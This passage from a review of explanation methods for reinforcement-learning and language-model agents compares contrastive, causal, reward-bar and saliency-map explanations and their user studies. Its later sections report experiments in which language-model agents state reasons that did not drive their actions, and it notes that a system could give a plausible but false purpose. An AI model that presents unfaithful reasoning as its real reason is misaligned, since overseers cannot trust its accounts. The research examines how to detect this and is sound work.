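where s_p and s_q are the states that the agent reaches a fixed number of steps after its chosen action and after the alternative. The experiments used seven steps. Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing states as HIGHLIGHTS does, by comparing the values of the actions themselves. That tended to pick moments when the car would return to its original path straight after the forced action, so the two futures looked almost the same.

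COViz shows only what would have happened if the agent had chosen the foil, much like a simulation that forces a car to stay in its lane. Viewers have to infer for themselves why the agent avoided the foil.

Participants had to work out what three simulated drivers prioritised. Each driver had learned from different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. One received 8 for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. After watching four scenes, participants answered questions such as whether the driver prioritised speed or changing lanes. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types of local explanation, each with a different driver.

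| Explanation | Correct, first study | Satisfaction (1 to 7), first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | 5.4 | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 4.9 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.1 | 48% |
| COViz with reward bars | 64% | 5.3 | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than everything else in both studies, while COViz and the reward bars did not differ significantly from each other. The 11-point gap between COViz and the plain scenes comes closest to measuring the effect of contrast on its own. Amitai and colleagues report no test of that gap, so it may be due to chance.

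A score of 42% is also fairly low. If participants could only choose between two rewards, guessing would give 50%. Amitai and colleagues write that both methods beat guessing, which could only be true if participants had a third option, such as "no preference".

The gain from the combination is more convincing, but it may not come from the video. As the researchers describe the displays, the bars on their own covered only the action the agent chose, while the bars in the combination covered both actions. People who saw the combination could therefore compare the agent's expectations as well as the outcomes. The rise from 45% to 64% is good evidence that a comparison helps people who can already see what the agent expects to gain. Testing whether they need the video would require another group that sees bars for both actions but no video.

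In the second study, the combination always came last, so practice may have helped. The first study did not have this problem and gave nearly the same result.

In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, although participants had done much better with the combination. One called it "too confusing". In the first study, the people who saw only the scenes gave the fewest correct answers but were the most satisfied, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

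### Using the question to shorten the answer

Contrast can also remove information. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, generates explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which explicitly store their beliefs, their goals and the plans that would achieve those goals. The plans form a tree in which some goals require every step below them and others offer a choice. The system can read an agent's reasons from this tree instead of inferring them from behaviour.

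In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, use the machine in Ann's office if she is there, or pay for coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. When a user asks why it fetched its own card, it has six reasons:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- A staff card is available.
- It has a card of its own.
- Ann is not in her office.
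- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.

If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the system keeps only two reasons: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. The system leaves out the goal that both cards would serve and the reasons for choosing the kitchen.

How many reasons a contrast removes depends on the foil. If we apply the same rules to "instead of going to the shop", all six reasons remain, because the two plans separate at the top of the tree. The answer still includes Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop.

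Winikoff measured how much contrast typically shortens explanations, using 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive versions stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew longer.

He then tested the explanations on people and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for each situation.

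People preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The wording of the explanations may account for these differences. In one situation where people preferred the contrastive version, the robot's full explanation is that it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, and wants to collect everything it needs. Its contrastive explanation is just that all the ingredients are at home.

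In the two situations where the full explanation did better, the contrastive one answered a question that few people would ask. In one, a robot explains that it flipped a pancake with a spatula "because I have a spatula". Winikoff points out that the foil was tossing the pancake by hand movement alone, which readers may not have thought of, and that the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery heads for a charging station. It explains that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station, and doesn't mention the low battery.

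Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, and both differences were significant. The drone result may have another cause, though. In two of its three situations, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation wrongly gives its task as guiding a responder. The contrastive versions leave the task out, so their readers never saw the mistake.

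Ratings of explanation quality did not differ significantly in any situation. People felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in only one of the six situations. Six tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time even if the explanations made no difference.

Neither type of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two situations where the right action was fairly obvious, the spatula and the charging station, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower trust. Being given four reasons for an obviously sensible action may also make people start to doubt it.

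The filter also removed every stated goal, so this study does not measure the effect of contrast by itself. All six full explanations mention a goal of the system or something it is supposed to do, and none of the contrastive ones does. Leaving out the goals did little harm, probably because the participants had already read that the robot was making pancakes and the drone was helping with a rescue. In Amitai and colleagues' experiments, participants did not know the drivers' goals, and their task was to work them out.

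Winikoff cites a study by Omeiza and colleagues that found a more specific benefit of contrast. People who received contrastive explanations of autonomous vehicles' behaviour understood no more than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Giving the comparison a reason

People who see two actions compared may still need to know what makes one better. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested this fairly directly in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, because two of their explanations compare the same two paths and only one gives a reason in words.

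Their method trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns while the agent does, from the same experience, using the rule

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from source c, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of strength. Suppose that the delivery robot receives a penalty of 20 for driving down the stairs, and γ is 0.9. One step from the stairs, their influence is 20, two steps away it is 18, and three steps away it is about 16. The influence therefore rises as the robot gets closer, even if the robot would never drive down them.

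When a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the system simulates both routes, averages each influence along each one, and mentions the influences that differ. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent through an area influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, so going up feels safer.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this on 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, but participants did not know which. In the first round, the experimenters chose the dangerous shape only after each participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, usually with an explanation, and made two more predictions with the same shape still dangerous.

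| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% |
| Average value of each path | 67% |
| Map of the value of every position | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 55% |

Experiential explanations did significantly better than only one alternative, which was showing the correct answer alone. The comparison with average values is the most informative, because those explanations were also contrastive. They told people, for example, that the average value was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. The published percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people with the experiential explanations and 14 of 21 with the averages. This difference of four people could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the averages gave people nothing they could use on a new map.

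The study's other results also favoured the experiential explanations. People rated them as easier to understand than the averages (4.4 against 3.3 out of 5), and 81% described them as useful, compared with 48% for the averages. When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of the experiential group used the kinds of information in the explanation. In the group that saw the averages, 28% did so, and many relied on what the agent had done before.

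However, the test suited the new method very well, because people mainly had to learn which shape was dangerous, and the explanation included this. A plain statement that the agent avoids blue obstacles might have worked just as well without a second path. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also built a version with 15 influence predictors for Crafter, a game like Minecraft, but report no user study of it.

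### Better scenes or reward bars

The experiment by Septon and colleagues separated an overview of the agent from information about its rewards. They chose scenes from each agent's behaviour either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random, which favours common situations. Half of the participants saw the scenes as short videos, and the other half saw a still image of each scene with reward bars. This gave four groups:

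| | Random scenes | HIGHLIGHTS scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reward bars** | Videos | Videos |
| **With reward bars** | Still images and bars | Still images and bars |

The experiment had 127 participants for the highway game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent between them. The highway agents included the three that Amitai and colleagues later used, and the Pac-Man agents had different preferences for normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts.

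The reward bars accounted for most of the gain. Both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them in each game, even though they did not see the videos. Choosing scenes with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random significantly improved overall results only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people without bars.

HIGHLIGHTS scenes may have helped more than random scenes when an agent's preferences were close together. One driver received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars and HIGHLIGHTS scenes judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw bars and random scenes. But the confidence intervals (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%) overlap considerably.

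This experiment also gives some evidence that people can learn an agent's priorities without being shown a contrasting action. The bars covered every action the driver could have taken in the highway game, but only the action the agent chose in Ms. Pac-Man, because several of that game's controls do the same thing. The bars still produced a clear gain in Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001, compared with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway).

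However, the bars nearly showed the answer. Participants had to rank an agent's rewards, and the bars displayed how much it expected from each one. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the correct answers were also based partly on the values shown in the bars. A maze contains far more normal pills than power pills, so an agent may concentrate on normal pills even though each is worth less. The researchers therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its actions and its values for the different rewards over several games.

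The result also gives little evidence about whether people need an overview at all, because all four groups had one and the comparison was between two ways of choosing the scenes.

Participants hardly noticed how much the bars had helped them. In the highway task, satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.3 and 5.4 out of 7 in the three groups with bars or HIGHLIGHTS scenes, and 4.9 in the group with random videos.

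### What a car was trying to do

Reward bars show an agent's purpose in numbers, but people normally describe purpose in words. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of explanation people give for a car's behaviour and which they value. They compared counterfactual explanations with teleological and mechanistic ones, which CEMA also produces. For a car that stops at a crossing, the teleological explanation might be "It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe", the mechanistic one "It stopped because pedestrians were crossing", and the counterfactual one "If nobody had been crossing, it would not have stopped."

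In the first part of the study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained what a blue car did. Each person saw seven of 14 scenes and answered a separate prompt for each kind of explanation and another for a plain description. In the second part, 382 other people rated 986 of the explanations but none of the plain descriptions. They judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and how much it referred to the car's goals, to other road users, and to the road layout or traffic laws.

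People rated explanations written for the teleological prompt significantly higher than those written for the counterfactual prompt. The best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how strongly people felt it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This also best predicted whether they thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

The experimenters told half of the people in the first part that the blue car was self-driving and just called it a car for the other half. People referred to the mental states of self-driving cars about as often as to those of human drivers.

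Explanations that stated a purpose were not always rated highly. In one scene, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. One teleological explanation, that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5, but another, that it "just followed the directions", scored 2.1. The highest-rated mechanistic explanation that the researchers print for this scene mentions the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn, and also scored 4.8.

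The wording of the prompts complicates the comparison. For the teleological prompt, participants had to explain why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal", so they had to address a contrast as well as a purpose. For the counterfactual prompt, they had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. A fallen tree would be a correct answer, even though it has nothing to do with why the car actually stopped. Some participants also struggled to think of any change in certain scenes. The low ratings may therefore be partly due to an awkward question.

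The link between purpose and quality has a similar weakness. The same people rated both, one after the other, so someone who liked an explanation may also have rated it higher for conveying the car's goals. The raters also did not have to predict anything, so the study shows which explanations people find good, but not which ones teach them most.

Counterfactual explanations had done better in earlier experiments. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one by Celar and Byrne, in which an app decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied when told that three drinks would have kept the person under the limit than when told that five had put the person over it. Counterfactual explanations have also helped people predict such systems. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the systems are different. An app that applies a simple rule has no apparent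 aims, and knowing where the limit lies tells the user nearly everything about it, whereas a car in traffic seems to have intentions that people want to know.

### Where the advantage of causal methods may come from

Given these results, much of the advantage in the StarCraft experiment probably came from telling people the agent's goal, which the relevant-variable explanations left out. Reward bars also reveal the agent's goal, and they improved people's answers in both of Septon and colleagues' games without using a causal model of the environment.

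Contrast seems to help mainly when it comes with a meaningful reason. People did well when they could compare both the outcomes of two actions and the rewards the agent expected from each. They did less well with the outcomes alone, and comparing two average values may not have helped at all. The causal explanation quoted from the driving study also gave people a meaningful reason, namely an imminent collision and an empty lane.

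People do not seem to value the causal form for its own sake. They gave lower ratings to explanations like "If nobody had been crossing, it would not have stopped" than to ones like "it stopped to keep the pedestrians safe", even though the first kind states a causal dependence more explicitly. A designer who only wants good ratings could probably get them by stating a sensible goal in plain words.

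But an explanation can give a sensible goal that the agent doesn't have. If the delivery robot actually chooses its route by the time of day, a system could still say that it turned left rather than right to avoid a crowded corridor. This false explanation would include a contrast, a relevant detail and a purpose. None of the experiments compared a true explanation with a false one that was equally clear and purposeful, so they could not detect the main benefit that a causal method is supposed to provide.

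## How accurate is each kind of explanation, and what does it cost?

Participants in user studies can rarely check whether an explanation is true. To find out, researchers have to test it against the agent, for example by using it to predict what the agent will do or by changing the factor it cites. Both causal and non-causal explanations have failed such tests.

### When the model predicts the wrong action

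Madumal and colleagues used their action influence model to predict agents' next actions in StarCraft II and five standard test problems. They assumed that the agent would take the action with the largest predicted effect. The table gives the accuracy for three ways of fitting the model's equations. The last column shows the accuracy expected from guessing randomly among the actions.

| Problem | Linear equations | Decision trees | Neural networks | Random guess |
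|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% | – |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% | 17% |
| LunarLander | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% | 25% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% | 33% |
| CartPole | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 50% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 25% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. If an agent attacked in nine steps out of ten, anyone could score 90% by always answering "attack". Madumal and colleagues do not report how often each agent took its most common action.

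In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the linear model mispredicted nearly a third of the agent's actions. If a user asks why the agent took one of those actions, the system still gives a reason, worded the same way as for an action it predicted correctly. Madumal and colleagues assume that a model that cannot predict the agent is no use to the user.

A wrong prediction does not show what went wrong. Even if the equations describe the spacecraft well, the agent may have some reason to avoid the action with the largest effect. The cause is clearer for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, because the model cannot accurately handle its continuous actions. The system could at least compare its prediction with the real action each time and warn the user when they differ.

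Fitting the equations took at most 3.3 seconds in any of the six problems. Once someone has drawn the graph, this method needs very little computation.

### When the graph is wrong

Accurate predictions do not show that the arrows in a graph are right. In the corridor experiment, two opposite models fitted every observation equally well. Suppose the caretaker switches off the corridor lights whenever he closes the door at six. An analyst leaves the door out of the graph and draws an arrow from the lights to the robot's turn. The fitted equation predicts every evening turn in the log, and the system gives the building manager the explanation that the robot turned left because the lights were off. She has no reason to doubt this until somebody switches off the lights at noon and the robot turns right.

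Learning the graph from data reduces this risk but does not remove it. Yu and colleagues could measure the accuracy of their learned graph only in an environment they had designed, where they knew the true dependencies. In LunarLander and StarCraft II, they report no accuracy score and could only judge whether the graph's arrows made sense.

A missing arrow can mislead. In LunarLander, the method used by Yu and colleagues found nothing that influences whether the spacecraft comes to rest, because the trained agent's flights contained too little evidence. They conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. This does not follow, because an agent may be aiming for something it rarely achieves. A graph with fewer arrows is also easier to read, but each of its equations uses less information and predicts less accurately.

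Choosing the wrong variables can be as harmful as drawing the wrong arrows. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that picks from numbered options. It sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. An analyst asks what it would have done if a lion had approached instead, but option 2 is now to face the lion. A causal model of the agent's text makes "2" more likely because the agent wrote "2" before, so it predicts that a cautious agent would be brave. The paper's solution is to work with the action's meaning, such as how courageous it is.

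### The cost of searching for causes

Nashed and Goldman's method searches for causes in the agent's own decision process, and the computation needed for an exact search grows quickly with the number of factors. Each of n factors is either in a proposed set of causes or not, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Their definition of cause also lets the analyst vary other factors at the same time, so each factor can be in the set, vary alongside it, or keep its actual value. That gives 3ⁿ combinations, or 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ after excluding those in which the set is empty.

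| Factors | Possible sets of causes | Combinations of a set and other factors to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 58,025 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 3.5 billion |

The analyst then has to try different values for the factors in each combination. For MeanRESP, the algorithm that scores causes, Nashed and Goldman give a worst-case running time of 2²ⁿ × D, where D is the number of possible states. The robot that repairs itself has four state factors with 9, 6, 6 and 3 possible values, so D is 972 and the bound is about 249,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. With 20 yes/no factors, the bound is 2⁶⁰ steps, which would take over 36 years at a billion steps per second.

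Their exact algorithm for rewards and transition probabilities scales worse, because its running time grows with 2ᵐ for m variables and every possible transition has its own variable. A process with only 10 states and two actions can have 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 transition probabilities, and 2²⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁰. Building the graph is much faster, since its running time grows only with the square of the number of states and with how far ahead the analysis looks.

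Nashed and Goldman point out that the real cost is usually well below these bounds. An analyst normally tests only a few of the variables, MeanRESP stops early when it can, and most states lead to only a few others. For larger problems they suggest several approximations besides sampling and looking fewer steps ahead:

- **Limit how many other factors can vary.** This can hide causes. With a limit of zero, the system would not find the closed door or the low battery as separate causes of the robot's left turn, only the pair.
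- **Replace many variables with one rule.** If a robot is equally likely to slip on every square, the analyst can vary one probability instead of hundreds. The analysis then cannot single out one slippery square.
- **Keep only the most influential variables at each stage of the search.** This is called beam search, and it may discard a variable that matters only in combination with another.

Nashed and Goldman say the older, non-causal methods need little computation and are easy to implement. This is true of many of them, such as HIGHLIGHTS, which mostly has to compare the values of actions while the agent plays. But Hayes and Shah's system for answering questions from a log slows down exponentially as the number of predicates grows. Searching through combinations takes a lot of computation whether or not the result is causal.

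### True of the record but wrong about the reason

A non-causal explanation can describe an agent's recorded behaviour correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. The best-known evidence concerns *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Many programs make them by blurring or covering small areas of the image and measuring how the output changes. This is an intervention, but only on pixels, and people use the maps to make claims about what an agent recognises or intends.

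Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. One was that a racing agent recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race. Researchers had supported only 3 of the 46 claims with further experimental evidence, which shows that such claims were rarely checked but not how many were false.

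Atrey and colleagues then tested three such hypotheses on agents they had trained, using versions of two Atari games in which the researchers could move objects and change the score.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to make a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the saliency map did highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The map is therefore poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still do so, because the experiment did not measure where it sent the ball.

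In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps or replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it.

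The last hypothesis was that the Amidar agent pays more attention to enemies when they are close. In 1,000 frames of play, the researchers found a statistically significant correlation in this direction for only one of the five enemies, and a weaker one in the opposite direction for another. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, distance had no detectable effect on the highlighting of any of them, including the two that had shown correlations.

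Researchers have since developed more systematic tests. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) presents what it describes as the first computational evaluation of whether saliency maps for such agents are faithful. One of its measures checks whether the pixels a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. But *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still notes that researchers rarely test their interpretations by experiment. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, also warns that the results of such tests depend on choices such as how large an area the tester changes and what replaces it.

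### Failures that never reach the record

Summaries can miss the failure someone most needs to know about, because it may not be in the recordings. Suppose the delivery robot drives down the stairs once in every 1,000 runs. If someone summarises 50 runs, as many as Amir and Amir used, the chance that none of them includes a fall is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of recording at least one fall. Even then, HIGHLIGHTS might not select that clip, and a policy graph could not show what led to the fall unless that had been recorded too.

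### Do language-model agents act on the reasons they state?

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. A user could read this text as an explanation, but it may be a plausible justification that did not determine the action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes this problem with agents' plans and their reasons for using tools. Researchers can test for it by changing the reasoning. For example, *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from that point.

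Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a task with locked and unlocked files. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files without touching any locked file. From time to time, a background program switched a file between locked and unlocked, and announced which file it was but not its new state. The agent had to work that out from the history. In 400 saved situations, Mouseli and Moayedi varied the text that came just before the agent's command. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

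| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) |
| An accurate list of locked and unlocked files | 32 of 101 (32%) |
| A row of dots as long as its own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) |
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) |

The content of the reasoning matters, since dots of the same length did not help. Mouseli and Moayedi also created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When given its reasoning for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the correct history was still in its context. That is almost as often as it moved the file when it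 was unlocked (45 pairs).

Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, except when the file's state had changed once since the start. In that case, it moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. It rarely moved the file even when allowed to, so the swap had little behaviour to redirect.

When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning rather than the fact it gave in support, although a user would naturally take that fact to be the reason.

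Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar dependence in gpt-oss-20b when it navigated a grid with a key and a locked door. They paired the description of one situation with reasoning from another that had led to a different action, and made the model choose immediately. On average, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and at most 0.17 to its original action.

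Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which action the model preferred each time. The preference typically stopped changing about halfway through. They could identify where the text stated a choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these the preference had settled earlier. Anything that first appeared in the text after the preference settled cannot have brought about the choice, but it could still have overturned it. Even when the model had given a probability of at least 0.95 to the action it originally went on to choose, adding a sentence saying that another action was correct made it switch in 62.5% of cases.

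How much an agent depends on its written reasoning also varies with the task. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports that a model in a household game usually chose the better of two actions even without giving reasons (80.75% of the time, compared with 86.5% when it gave them).

In all these experiments, the researchers tested whether the text affects the action, not whether the reasons in the text are true. A delivery robot that runs on a language model might turn left because it is evening, but write, "The door on the right is closed, so I will turn left." Replacing this sentence might well change the turn, which would make the text a cause of the action. But if someone opened the door, the robot would still write the same sentence and turn left. To test the stated reason, an experimenter has to change the door as well as the text.

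### Comparing the methods

The table covers the main methods. In most cases, someone has to intervene to detect a failure, even when the explanation makes no causal claim.

| Method | What it needs | What it answers | How it fails | How to detect a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the environment | Named variables, and a graph that people draw or a program learns | "Why this action and not that one?" | A wrong arrow leads to a wrong cause, or the agent acts for reasons outside the model | Compare predicted and real actions, and change the cited variable |
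| Search for causes in the decision process | A policy that gives an action for any state, or the whole decision process | "Which facts, rewards or probabilities made the difference?" | The search takes too long, or an approximation drops a cause | Compare with an exact search on a small problem, and change the cited factor |
| Simulated alternatives | A simulator with realistic agents | "What if the other car had not been there?" | Simulated agents behave differently from real ones | Compare simulated runs with recorded ones |
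| Policy summary | Many recorded runs, and for HIGHLIGHTS the agent's values | "How does it behave in general?" | It leaves out rare failures and dangers that the agent has not learned | Record more runs, and search them for known kinds of failure |
| Answers from a log | A log and well-chosen predicates | "When do you do this?" | A coincidence in the log takes the place of the reason | Break the coincidence, for example by closing the door at noon |
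| Saliency map | The agent's network and its input images | "Which parts of the image affect the output?" | People read aims and concepts into highlighted pixels | Move or change the object in the game and watch what the agent does |
| Stated reasons of a language model | An agent that writes out its reasoning | "Why did you do that?" | The text comes after the choice, or gives a false reason | Remove or swap the text, and separately change the fact that it cites |
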